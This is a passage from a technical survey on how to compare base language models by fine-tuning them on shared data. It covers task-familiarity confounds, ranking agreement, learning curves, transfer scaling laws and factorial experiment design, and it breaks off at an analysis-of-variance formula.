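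Some of these effects of scale and design are small, and OLMo 1B is a weak model by current standards, but the argument does not depend on model size. Testing a base model before tuning measures what it can do now, while a developer who plans to fine-tune it needs to know how much fine-tuning could improve it. The direct way to compare several base models on this is to give them all the same tuning.

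## Giving every base model the same fine-tuning data

To find out which base model will be best after fine-tuning, a tester can tune every base model on the same dataset with the same training recipe, then compare their scores. The gap between two bases is P(b₁, d) − P(b₂, d), where d is the shared dataset. This gap comes from the bases, apart from random variation in training and differences in how well the recipe suits each model.

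Fine-tuning every base model on the same data tests only one dataset, so it can't show whether the base models would rank differently with another dataset.

The best learning rate for fine-tuning differs between base models, so using one rate for all of them may put some at a disadvantage. It is fairer to try the same several learning rates on every base model and pick each model's best result using a separate validation set. This search multiplies the number of training runs, and many testers use a single set of training settings instead.

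### Practice for the test

Some base models have had more training than others on the kind of question a test contains. Developers of several newer models mixed instruction data into pretraining, rewrote documents as questions and answers, or chose their pretraining data by its effect on benchmark scores. This gives a model task familiarity without showing it the test items, which would be contamination. A model with this training can score higher than one without it before fine-tuning, even if the two would be equally good afterward.

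Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, first posted in 2024, measured how large this advantage is. They took 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and divided them at November 2023, about when developers' reports began to mention such practices. Their main tests were GSM8K and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. To compare old and new models at equal pretraining cost, they fitted

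A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε.

A is accuracy, C is the number of arithmetic operations in pretraining, r is the accuracy from guessing and ε is noise. Models with log C below c do no better than guessing. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' lead in accuracy at equal compute.

Before tuning, the newer models scored 7.3 points higher than the older ones on MMLU and 19.1 points higher on GSM8K. The experimenters then tuned all 56 models on the same data: about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU, and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The older models gained far more from this tuning, and the gap fell to 0.5 points on both tests, too little to distinguish from zero.

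In a second experiment, the experimenters deliberately created the lead by giving the larger of the older models one pass through the same practice data. They then compared these models with versions that had not had the practice. The practised versions led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models had. Tuning both groups further on the same data cut the gap to 0.6 points.

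The most convincing evidence comes from changing the test format, without any training. ARC Challenge (school science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing how an everyday scene continues) normally use a cloze format, in which the tester compares the probabilities that the model gives to each complete answer. In that format, older and newer models were at most 1.2 points apart. When the tester instead listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU normally does, the newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC Challenge and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Switching MMLU to the cloze format cut their lead from 6.8 points to 0.8. Both formats used the same questions and required the same facts, so the newer models' advantage on these tests was mostly skill at picking from a list.

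The case is weaker for GSM8K, where no change of layout removed the gap, and 600,000 maths problems, or about 200 million tokens, are enough to teach a model some mathematics. The newer models may have been better at maths because their pretraining contained more of it, and the older ones may then have caught up through tuning. Tuning all the models on the same data removes any advantage that the data can supply, whether familiarity or skill. That distinction matters to anyone who wants to know whether the newer models could reason better, but hardly matters to a developer who plans to tune on a lot of maths anyway.

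A new base model can still be better than an old one, even if the two perform equally well for the same pretraining compute, because developers now spend that compute on smaller models and more text. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B closely matched Llama 2 70B, which took a similar amount of compute to pretrain. Someone who downloads a base model pays to tune and run it, but not to pretrain it, and will much prefer the 8B model.

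Giving every model the same fine-tuning also lets a tester rank small models that only guess when untuned. Among the older models, the fitted point at which MMLU accuracy rises above chance was 1.3 × 10²² operations before tuning and 5.6 × 10²⁰, about 23 times lower, after tuning on 64,000 practice questions. A straight-line fit to log C explained 95% of the variance in accuracy after tuning, compared with 63% before. This agrees with Sun and Dredze's finding that some gains from pretraining appear only after fine-tuning.

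### Whether tests agree on the best base

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) examined whether a ranking of base models holds for more than one task, using 61 models and 24 benchmarks. For each benchmark, they tuned every model on up to 50,000 of that benchmark's own training examples, for five passes, at three learning rates, and kept the version that did best on validation data. This procedure, which they call train-before-test, produced 1,464 tuned models, one for each pair of model and benchmark. Some of the 61 starting models were not strictly base models, because developers had already tuned them to follow instructions.

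Kendall's τ measures how closely two benchmarks agree in ranking models. It is the share of model pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ between benchmarks was 0.52 without tuning and 0.76 with it. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks agreed on 76% of model pairs on average before tuning and 88% after. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For the two maths tests, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84, so even tests of the same subject had disagreed a good deal before tuning.

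A principal component analysis, which finds the single quantity that best accounts for the variation in a table of scores, gave a similar result. That quantity explained 70% of the variance before tuning and 86% after, and it was higher for models pretrained with more compute. Among Qwen models alone, the share of variance it explained rose from 74% to 93%. On this evidence, base models differ after task-specific tuning mostly in a general strength that helps on nearly every test.

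Among base models, this order largely existed before tuning. Zhang and colleagues measured perplexity on Wikipedia, StackExchange and research papers from 2025, which none of the models could have seen. The base models' ranking by perplexity before tuning agreed well with their ranking by benchmark score after tuning, with an average τ of 0.78. For instruction-tuned models the average τ was only 0.51, presumably because instruction tuning improves benchmark scores while making a model worse at predicting ordinary text.

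The range of models makes agreement easier than it would be in practice. The models run from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and almost any sensible test will put the smallest and largest in the right order. A developer usually has to choose among a few models of similar size, and an average τ over all pairs is a poor guide to how well a test ranks those. The choice of benchmarks may also raise agreement. Zhang and colleagues dropped six benchmarks because of anomalies in tuning, such as scores that failed to improve for more than a fifth of the models, and common tuning works badly in those cases.

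### Reinforcement learning in place of a common dataset

Many tests have no training set, and when several datasets are suitable, the choice between them may affect the result. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, argue that this makes comparisons between models unreliable for reasoning tasks. They fine-tuned one base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, separately on 1,000 examples from each of four collections of reasoning problems. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style maths problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection.

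That effect is large, but it was measured on a single base. If a worse dataset lowered every base's score by the same 16 points, their order would not change. The order depends on the dataset only if base and data interact strongly enough, and an experiment with one base can't measure an interaction. The worry is still reasonable, given the interactions that Harada and colleagues found. A tester can address it by repeating the comparison with a second shared dataset.

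Wang and Heckel's own solution doesn't require a dataset. They use reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In the first stage, the model trains on a single question with a known answer, which teaches it the expected format. In the second, it trains on the test questions without their answers. The model answers each question several times, and the training program rewards the most common final answer.

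This procedure could overfit to the test, so the researchers also trained on half of the MATH-500 questions and tested on the other half. Scores on the two halves were nearly the same. Replacing the single labelled question changed the score by less than 1 point, but replacing a whole dataset is a much larger change.

They then used the method to study fine-tuning itself, comparing Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions that other researchers had tuned for reasoning. In published results, the tuned versions beat the base by an average of 27 points. After every model had gone through the two stages, the gap almost vanished, and the base beat several of the tuned versions. One exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had been tuned on the output of a much stronger model and kept its lead.

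Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning are artifacts of task familiarity. The gains may have a somewhat different explanation, because the second stage trains a model towards the answer it gives most often. If a model gets a question right on 60% of its attempts, the correct answer will usually win the majority vote, and training pushes the model towards giving it every time. If the model is right on 30% of attempts and gives the same wrong answer on 50%, training pushes it towards the wrong answer. So the second stage mostly makes a model more consistent. If that closes the gap, much of what the published tuning added was probably also consistency, along with format. A developer could have obtained both from the same base without a labelled dataset.

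The method is most attractive where labelled data are scarce. Wang and Heckel tested base models on clinical diagnosis from patient records. The models scored low before tuning, but after the two stages they were about as accurate as human doctors.

### Six base models and the same 6.33 billion tokens

The developers of 801-30B-A3B fine-tuned six recent base models on the same data, at a much larger scale and without reinforcement learning. Their tuning mix, described in *No Second Run*, contains 6.33 billion tokens: about 2 billion each of maths, science and code, and 0.33 billion of instruction following. All six models have 26 to 35 billion parameters, of which only 3 or 4 billion are active for any one token.

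| Base model | Average before | Average after | MATH-500 before | MATH-500 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 76.67 | 83.76 | 83.0 | 98.4 |
| 801-30B-A3B | 73.13 | 81.34 | 73.2 | 98.4 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 73.07 | 79.88 | 74.0 | 97.2 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 68.49 | 78.82 | 76.0 | 96.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 66.16 | 78.27 | 76.6 | 96.4 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 55.73 | 63.48 | 36.2 | 84.8 |

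The six models rank in the same order by average score before and after tuning. Each average covers 13 tests, but the two sets share only four, so subtracting one average from the other does not give the gain from tuning. The matching order is more informative because it held even though most of the tests changed.

Results on individual tests are less consistent. On MATH-500, 801-30B-A3B was the weakest of the top five before tuning and tied for first afterwards. The four models other than Qwen3.5 and Gemma finished in the reverse of their original order.

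Without Gemma, the range on MATH-500 shrank from 9.8 points to 2.0. The range also shrank on the other three shared tests, most of all on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, where it fell from 24.0 points to 5.6. These smaller ranges could suggest, but don't prove, that the tuning data made the choice of base model nearly irrelevant.

Much of the shrinkage in the gap between MATH-500 scores comes from the scores nearing 100%. Before tuning, the weakest of the five models made 1.6 times as many errors as the strongest. After tuning, it made 2.25 times as many, with 18 wrong answers out of 500 (a score of 96.4%) against 8 (98.4%). On the log-odds scale, the gap widened from 0.58 to 0.83. The final order is uncertain, though, because a difference of ten questions is only about two standard errors.

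On harder tests, where no model scored near the maximum, the choice of base still changed scores by 11 to 12 points. The models tuned from the same five bases scored from 60.0% to 71.0% on problems from HMMT, a maths competition held in February 2026, and from 65.7% to 77.4% on the programming test LiveCodeBench v5.

Format and testing conditions also affect the scores before tuning. The untuned models answered most tests without examples, and on GSM8K and HumanEval they could write at most 2,048 tokens. The tuned models could write up to 32,768, enough for a long chain of reasoning. Qwen3's MMLU-Pro score rose from 45.2% to 77.4% after tuning, and a gain that large seems to reflect a change in how the model answers more than new knowledge of the 14 subjects tested.

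The common fine-tuning closed most of Gemma's gap on easy maths but left a large one on hard maths. Its GSM8K score rose from 68.5% to 93.8%, about 2 points behind the best model, so most of its original deficit there came from trouble with instructions or something equally easy to fix. On the 2026 AIME, a much harder maths competition, it scored 45.7%, while the others scored between 78.7% and 87.6%. That gap could come from a weakness in the base model, or the common recipe may have suited Gemma less well than it suited the others.

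The models' ranking also depends on which ability is tested. On five tests of long documents, factual knowledge and learning from context, 801-30B-A3B came first with an average of 28.7%, ahead of Qwen3.5 at 20.5%. Nemotron-3.5-Lightning fell from third to last. The largest gap was on SimpleQA-verified, a test of obscure facts, where 801-30B-A3B scored 34.5% and the others scored between 7.0% and 12.0%. All six models were fine-tuned on the same data, most of it maths, science and code, so this difference almost certainly comes from pretraining.

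The developers' own model may have an advantage in all these comparisons. During pretraining, they repeatedly fine-tuned checkpoints on this same data mix and used the results to revise their pretraining recipe. In effect, they selected a base model for its performance after this particular fine-tuning, which the makers of the other five models could not do. A comparison run by an outside tester on a different dataset would be fairer. The design also fixes the amount of data, and the developers report elsewhere in the paper that 801-30B-A3B and Qwen3 improve at different rates as that amount grows.

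### Checkpoints from a single run

A developer can also fine-tune checkpoints from a pretraining run on the same data to judge whether more pretraining is still helping. The 801-30B-A3B team did this with 23 checkpoints and compared the tuned scores with the untuned ones.

Between 4.1 and 7 trillion tokens of pretraining, the average score before fine-tuning fell from 60.96 to 60.76, while the average after fine-tuning rose from 65.34 to 66.83. Between 8.1 and 11.5 trillion tokens, the average rose from 64.59 to 65.21 before fine-tuning and from 70.54 to 72.93 after. Someone who looked only at the scores before fine-tuning might have stopped pretraining early.

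The checkpoints' rankings before and after tuning also differed. Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they match, was 0.796 for 13 earlier checkpoints with two passes of tuning, but only 0.438 for 10 later checkpoints with one pass. Among the 13, the checkpoint ranked first before tuning came third afterwards, and the one ranked sixth came first.

Several things besides a real change in order could lower these correlations. The later checkpoints had average scores within 1.2 points of each other before tuning, so small errors could easily change their order. The developers tuned each checkpoint with one random seed and warn against reading much into small differences.

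Noise can't be the whole explanation, however, because tuned scores that were mostly noise would not rise so steadily with pretraining time. In both groups, the checkpoints' rank by pretraining time has a correlation of 0.96 with their rank after tuning. For checkpoints from this run, pretraining time predicted performance after tuning much better than the untuned score did.

A bigger problem is that the two averages use different tests. The untuned average covers 22 benchmarks, seven of them on commonsense and general knowledge, whereas the 13 tests for tuned models lean towards maths and programming. Pretraining may have kept improving the model's maths and programming while its commonsense scores stood still. The two averages would then diverge even if tuning revealed no hidden ability. Scoring the untuned checkpoints on the same 13 tests would help settle this, although some of those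 tests may be too hard for an untuned model.

### Which abilities carry over from pretraining

The 801-30B-A3B averages combine many abilities, but Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) examined 20 benchmarks separately in *The Magic Correlations*. They pretrained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine data mixtures, then fine-tuned them all on Tulu-v2-mix, a general collection of instructions and responses. Each mixture paired one of three sources of web text with one of three proportions, from 25% to 65%. The rest was code and reference material such as Wikipedia.

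For each benchmark, they calculated the correlation between the nine scores before tuning and the nine after. A correlation near 1 means that a mixture's advantage in pretraining survives the tuning. Averaging their results within each group of tests gives:

| Ability | 240M models | 1B models |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense (7 tests) | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Science questions (4 tests) | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Whether one text follows from another (4 tests) | 0.43 | 0.63 |
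| Word and sentence meaning (5 tests) | 0.39 | 0.32 |

Scores on commonsense and science tests carried over fairly well, but scores on tests of meaning did not. The averages hide large differences between tests. HellaSwag had a correlation of 0.99 at both sizes. WiC, which tests whether models can tell if a word has the same sense in two sentences, had correlations of −0.07 and −0.43. MNLI had a correlation of −0.34 for the small models and 0.53 for the larger ones.

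With nine mixtures, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be distinguishable from zero at the usual 5% level. At each model size, nine of the 20 tests exceed this threshold. WiC's negative correlations are therefore compatible with no relation, and models this small may be guessing on it. A test with few questions can also show a weak correlation even when the ability carries over perfectly, and the tests range from 56 questions to more than 10,000 for HellaSwag. Test length doesn't explain the weak correlation on MNLI, which has nearly 10,000 questions.

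Fan and colleagues also found that mixtures that helped on one commonsense test often hurt on another, at both sizes. This seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that a single general strength dominates after tuning. The results probably differ because Zhang and colleagues' models vary enormously in pretraining compute, which helps on every test, while Fan and colleagues' models come in groups of nine that have the same size and differ only in pretraining text. The tuning also differed, because Tulu-v2-mix does not prepare a model for each benchmark separately. A developer choosing between bases of equal size should expect the best one to depend on the task.

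Results from small models did not always hold for larger ones. FineWeb-Edu is a web corpus filtered heavily for educational content, and RefinedWeb is filtered more lightly. Before tuning, the 240M models pretrained on mixtures with FineWeb-Edu beat those with RefinedWeb by 5.0 points on tests of whether one text follows from another. At 1B, the FineWeb-Edu models trailed by 4.4 points. Tuning narrowed both gaps, but the FineWeb-Edu models still led at 240M and trailed at 1B. The filtering may not be the cause, because the RefinedWeb mixtures also used a different collection of code. A developer who chose between these mixtures based on the 240M models would still have picked the worse one for this ability at 1B.

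## Learning curves: how much fine-tuning data a better base model is worth

A test at a single data budget measures the gap between two base models in points. Suppose base A beats base B by five points after both have trained on the same 10,000 examples. Closing that gap could take 2,000 more examples for B or 2 million, depending on how fast B is still improving.

A learning curve shows a model's score after fine-tuning as a function of the amount of fine-tuning data. If base model A is stronger than base model B, the vertical distance between their curves is A's lead in points, and the horizontal distance is how much more data B needs to reach the same score. The horizontal distance is useful because data costs money. It also avoids part of the scale problem described earlier. Two models with the same accuracy also have the same log-odds and error rate, so the amount of extra data B needs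 to match A is the same on every scale.

### Counting pretraining in characters of Python

In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) measured the value of pretraining as the amount of fine-tuning data it replaces. They trained models of many sizes to predict Python code, some from random weights and some after pretraining on English text. To match the loss of a pretrained model fine-tuned on D_F characters of Python, a model of the same size starting from random weights needs D_F + D_T characters, where D_T is the effective data transferred.

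When fine-tuning data was scarce, a simple formula fitted the results well:

D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β.

N is the number of non-embedding parameters. For pretraining on English, k was 1.9 × 10⁴, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38.

For a model with 40 million parameters fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, D_F^α is about 9.7 and N^β about 774, so D_T is about 142 million characters, or 475 times the fine-tuning data. Hernandez and colleagues estimate roughly 1,000 times in their own illustration of this case, so the formula can be off by a factor of two for an individual model. With ten times as much Python, D_T rises by only half, and the multiple falls to 72.

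Pretraining on an even mix of English and code in other programming languages raised k to 2.1 × 10⁵ and lowered α to 0.096. For the same model and the same 300,000 characters, D_T becomes about 546 million characters, 3.8 times the figure for English alone.

That ratio understates how much fine-tuning data the better base would save a developer, because D_T measures data for a model that starts from random weights. Setting D_F + D_T equal for the two bases shows that the English-only base would need about 124 million characters of fine-tuning data to match the mixed base, over 400 times what the mixed base got. This is probably near or past the limit of the formula's range, so the exact number is unreliable. The multiple is so large because α is small, which means D_T grows slowly as fine-tuning data is added.

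Some of the apparent transfer could have come from stray Python in the English text. Before any fine-tuning, the English-only models did about as well on Python as if 0.3% of their pretraining text had been Python. Hernandez and colleagues tested this explanation by adding that much Python to the pretraining text. If stray code had explained the result, the effective data should have doubled, but it increased by a factor of 4.5. Most of the benefit therefore came from English.

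D_T has limits as a general way to compare base models. Hernandez and colleagues studied only plain text prediction, with Python as the single target. D_T can also be negative. With more than 100 million characters of Python, models with 1 million parameters did better when trained from random weights than from pretrained ones, an effect the paper calls ossification. And because D_T always compares a pretrained model with one of the same size trained from scratch, its unit changes with model size.

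The biggest obstacle today is that the method needs a model that can learn the task from random weights. In the experiments described earlier, the best GSM8K score from random weights was 1.1%. No fine-tuning set of realistic size would make such a model match a pretrained one, so D_T can't be measured on GSM8K.

Effective data transferred can still be measured in fields where training from scratch works. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026) applied the same kind of formula to models of heart recordings. Pretraining saved data on all six tasks, but the exponent for model size was negative, unlike the positive exponent for Python, so smaller models saved relatively more. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) used effective data transferred to predict the loss in each domain of a fine-tuning mix, with five fitted parameters per domain.

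### Data the base has already learned

*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) dropped the comparison with random weights and modelled the loss directly, as a function of pretraining steps and fine-tuning examples. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, also modelled the loss directly, but fitted a separate curve for each base model. The usual formula was

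L(D) = (B / D^β + E)^α,

where L is the loss on test data and D the number of fine-tuning examples. Plotted with both axes logarithmic, this curve is steepest at the start and can only flatten.

In one study, researchers fine-tuned 30 models, with 100 million to 7 billion parameters, on three datasets covering English-to-Chinese translation, news summaries and a mix of instructions. They repeatedly doubled the number of examples, from 200 to about 1.6 million, with three runs at each size and a search for good training settings. Many of the learning curves started shallow and then steepened, which the usual formula cannot reproduce. Earlier work had mostly missed this because it began at around 100,000 examples, where the shallow part is over.

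Their rectified scaling law adds a term to the denominator:

L(D) = B / (D_l + D^β) + E.

D_l stands for data the model has in effect already learned in pretraining. While D^β is small compared with D_l, new examples hardly change the loss. The average error of the fit, measured on the logarithm of the loss, fell from 0.036 to 0.007. Both formulas have four parameters, so the improvement does not come from extra flexibility.

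D_l is not a number of examples, because the formula adds it to D^β instead of D. Suppose two invented bases have β = 0.5 and the same B and E, with D_l = 50 for the stronger and 20 for the weaker. They reach the same loss when 50 + √D₁ = 20 + √D₂:

| Examples for stronger base | Examples for weaker base | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 900 | – |
| 400 | 2,500 | 2,100 | 6.25 |
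| 1,000,000 | 1,060,900 | 60,900 | 1.06 |

The stronger base model's advantage grows when measured as the number of fine-tuning examples it saves, but shrinks when measured as the ratio of examples the two models need. The choice of scale therefore matters when comparing amounts of data, although it did not matter for the score.

The comparison is harder with real models because all four parameters differ between bases. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data. If the stronger base has a lower E, then once its loss falls below the weaker base's E, no amount of data will let the weaker one match it. Curves can also cross. Cerebras-GPT-256M looked better than LaMini-GPT-124M after fine-tuning on about 10,000 examples, but LaMini-GPT had the lower loss after fine-tuning on the full dataset. A higher D_l alone therefore does not show that a base is better.

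The good fit is stronger evidence for the shape of the curve than for the explanation of it. A model may improve slowly over the first few hundred examples for reasons other than prior knowledge of the task, and D_l could reflect any of them. *LENSLLM* (2025) derives a slow early phase and a faster later one from a mathematical bound on the error of a fine-tuned model.

### Trading model size for examples

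The rectified law treats each base separately, so it cannot predict what a larger model would do. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, pretrained their own models with 1 to 16 billion parameters and fine-tuned them on translation and summarization. They fitted

L(X, D) = A / (X^α · D^β) + E,

where X is either the number of parameters or the amount of pretraining data.

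This gives an exchange rate between the base and the fine-tuning data. Doubling X lowers the loss by as much as multiplying D by 2^(α/β). With the fitted exponents, doubling each property of the base is worth the following multiples of the fine-tuning data:

| Task and method | Double the model size | Double the pretraining data |
|---|---|---|
| English–German, full tuning | 11 | 2.6 |
| English–Chinese, full tuning | 5.4 | 2.3 |
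| Summaries, full tuning | 6.8 | 2.4 |
| English–German, LoRA | 22 | 4.7 |
| English–Chinese, LoRA | about 5,400 | about 150 |
| Summaries, LoRA | 13 | 5.4 |

In every row, doubling the model size helps more than doubling the pretraining data, which in turn helps more than doubling the fine-tuning data. The base model matters even more with LoRA, presumably because the frozen weights limit how much the model learns from extra examples.

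The figure of 5,400 is too unreliable for planning. For English–Chinese with LoRA, β is only 0.025, meaning that more data barely helped, so the exchange rate becomes very large. The figure is also a large extrapolation, because the experiments used 8,000 to 100,000 examples, only about a 12-fold range. The ranking can also differ in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) fits a similar law to image models and finds that pretraining data had the largest effect, followed by model size and then fine-tuning data.

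The form of the law also bears on the interaction between base and data. Subtracting E and taking logarithms gives

log(L − E) = log A − α log X − β log D,

so on this scale the base and the data have separate effects and no interaction. On the ordinary scale of loss they do interact, because the same extra data removes more loss from a weak base than from a strong one. Zhang, Liu and colleagues compared this law with an additive one, A/X^α + B/D^β + E, which has no interaction on the ordinary scale.

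For model size on English–German, the multiplicative law predicted held-out results with an average error of 0.0048, against 0.0079 for the additive law. Its error was also lower on English–Chinese, but slightly higher on summaries (0.014 against 0.013). *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) also found that the multiplicative law fitted better on the separate domains of the Pile, a large text collection. Together these results favour an interaction in the loss, though not by a wide margin.

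The multiplicative law implausibly implies that the smallest model would match the largest with unlimited fine-tuning data, because E is the same for every model size. It also extrapolated poorly in some cases. Zhang, Liu and colleagues fitted it to four model sizes, up to 8 billion parameters, and its predictions for the 16-billion model were far off on English–Chinese with LoRA. That model's pretraining had been unstable, which the number of parameters does not reflect. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) treats the base model's training history as a separate variable, in a joint law for model size, first-stage tokens and second-stage tokens, but the law covers continued pretraining rather than SFT.

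### A low start and a steep curve

Developers usually care about benchmark scores more than loss. *No Second Run* fits a straight line to the score against the logarithm of the amount of training:

s(N) = b + k log₁₀(N / N₀).

N is the number of fine-tuning steps at a fixed batch size, and N₀ is the step of the first checkpoint tested. The intercept b is the fitted score at that checkpoint, and the slope k is the gain from each tenfold increase in training. The untuned model's score is left out of the fit. Solving for the training needed to reach a target score s* gives

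N* = N₀ · 10^((s* − b) / k),

and dividing one base's N* by another's gives the data-savings ratio.

Take two invented bases with N₀ = 100 steps. Base A has b = 40 and k = 5, and base B has b = 30 and k = 10. The lines cross where

log₁₀(N / N₀) = (b_A − b_B) / (k_B − k_A) = 10 / 5 = 2,

which is at 10,000 steps and a score of 50. The ratio depends on the target:

| Target score | Steps for A | Steps for B | A's steps divided by B's |
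|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 1,000 | 3,162 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 60 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 10 |

A claim that B "needs ten times less data" is incomplete without a target score, because the ratio is the same for every target only when the two learning curves have equal slopes.

The developers compared 801-30B-A3B with Qwen3-30B-A3B on BFCL, which tests whether a model can call software functions correctly. At step 55, 801-30B-A3B scored 31.32 and Qwen3 scored 40.04, so a comparison at that step alone would have favored Qwen3. But 801-30B-A3B improved faster, with a fitted slope of 8.62 against 3.33 for Qwen3. It led at every shared checkpoint from step 697 onward and finished ahead at step 3,485, by 48.65 to 46.26.

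The intercepts in the crossing formula come from lines fitted to all the checkpoints. The first scores can't replace them, because a single score can lie well off its fitted line. The first scores differ by 8.72 points, and dividing that by the difference in slopes, 5.29, gives 1.65. This would put the crossing near step 2,450, about three and a half times too late. For the fitted lines to cross by step 697, their intercepts could differ by at most 5.8 points.

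On BFCL, the better base reduced the fine-tuning data needed by an estimated factor of 1.9 or 5.2, depending on the target score. If each model's line is drawn through its final score, 801-30B-A3B would have reached Qwen3's final 46.26 at about step 1,840, which gives the factor of 1.9. Qwen3 would need about 18,200 steps to reach 801-30B-A3B's final 48.65, which gives the factor of 5.2, although the two targets are only 2.4 points apart. The smaller estimate is more reliable because it lies within the range that the developers tested.

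On SWE-bench Pro, where models solve programming problems in real code repositories, 801-30B-A3B led Qwen3 throughout. Its score rose from 26.95 at step 30 to 43.37 at step 1,922, while Qwen3's rose from 0 to 8.76. The slopes were 9.15 for 801-30B-A3B and 5.03 for Qwen3.

Part of this lead probably comes from familiarity with the task, because the pretraining data of 801-30B-A3B included the kind of data a developer would use to fine-tune for SWE-bench Pro. It contained records of AI agents working on tasks from real repositories, drawn from a collection of more than 100 billion tokens. The developers produced these records with nine agent programs, including SWE-agent, which they also used to run SWE-bench Pro.

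### When the line is the wrong shape

It is easy to apply the formula for N* to curves it does not fit. One problem is that N counts training steps, which do not always use new data. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) kept the number of steps constant and varied how often the examples repeated. For both Olmo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, fewer examples with more repetition gave higher scores on hard maths and science questions. A developer can therefore move up such a curve without new data. A ratio of steps measures the saving in training time, and it measures the saving in examples only if neither run repeats them.

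Repetition can also lead to overfitting. *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026), on models for searching documents, criticizes earlier scaling laws in that field for assuming that a model sees each example once. Such laws cannot predict the lowest loss a model will reach before repetition starts to hurt it. A learning curve that always rises cannot predict a best score either, and it also misses cases where new data lowers the score.

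Checkpoints from one long run may also differ from finished runs on smaller datasets. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, which tends to improve the model, and a checkpoint from the middle is saved before this happens. Lin, Huang and colleagues avoided the problem by training a separate model for each dataset size, which takes more compute.

The ceiling on accuracy also distorts the slopes. A base model that starts with a high score can gain fewer percentage points even if it learns just as quickly. Fitting log-odds instead of percentages helps. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found that a power law for log accuracy predicted benchmark results well during pretraining, for models with up to 17 billion parameters. Whether the same form suits fine-tuning is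 an open question.

A learning curve can also appear to reach a ceiling when it hasn't. In *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), Qwen-3-8B learned to extract the points on which texts agree, differ or conflict. Most of the improvement came from the first 25% of the training data, and the rest brought modest gains. But going from 25% to 100% is only a fourfold increase, so a log-linear curve that rises 5 points with each tenfold increase in data would gain about 3. Plotting the amount of training data on a logarithmic axis shows whether the curve is really flattening.

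Zero scores cause the opposite problem by lowering the fitted slope. On SWE-bench Pro, Qwen3 scored 0 at its first three checkpoints, up to step 120. It may have been improving in ways the test could not detect, since a nearly correct program still fails. With those zeros included, the fitted slope is only 5.03 points per tenfold increase in training steps. Between step 120 and step 1,922, Qwen3 gained 8.76 points, or about 7.3 per tenfold increase, which is much closer to the 9.15 of 801-30B-A3B.

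The extrapolation depends heavily on which of those slopes is used. To reach 43.37 from its final score, Qwen3 would need about 58,000 times more training at a slope of 7.3, and about 7.6 million times more at 5.03. Neither figure is meaningful, but the scores do support a more modest claim. 801-30B-A3B scored higher after 30 steps than Qwen3 did after 1,922, so Qwen3 would need at least 64 times as many steps to reach 26.95.

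## Crossing many base models with many datasets

To find out whether the best base depends on the dataset, an experimenter can fine-tune every base on every dataset, which statisticians call a factorial experiment. The results fill in the whole table P(b, d) and let the experimenter estimate both main effects and the interaction.

### Filling the table fairly

An incomplete table can make the two factors impossible to separate. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026), a study of models for Bashkir, used full-parameter tuning for three small GPT-2 models. For three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, it used only QLoRA, a version of LoRA that stores the frozen weights at lower precision. On a measure of how well the models kept to Bashkir, the choice of model explained 81% of the variance, the tuning method 27% and the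 seed 8%. These figures add up to 116% because each model was tuned with only one method, so the method's 27% is already part of the model's 81%.

Each cell also needs several runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one LoRA tuning of a 35-billion-parameter model with three seeds, and scores differed more between seeds than between any of the datasets or recipes it compared. Depending on the seed, 3% to 41% of responses lacked the required answer line. Yet the model reasoned in Greek, as intended, in all three runs, so the number of runs an experiment needs depends on what it measures.

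Testing also adds noise. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models 20 times each on maths problems, changing only the random seed, and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the average of three runs has a standard error of 2.9 points, which is still larger than many differences between datasets.

The tuning settings are the hardest part to get right. If a shared learning rate suits some bases badly and does more harm on some datasets than on others, the results can look like an interaction between base and dataset. Ten bases, ten datasets and three seeds require 300 runs, and trying four learning rates everywhere would raise that to 1,200. A compromise is to choose the settings for each base on two of the datasets and then keep them fixed, which adds only 80 runs if each learning rate is tried once per base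 and dataset.

### Turning the table into shares

A two-way analysis of variance writes the score of each run as

y_bds = μ + α_b + δ_d + γ_bd + ε_bds.

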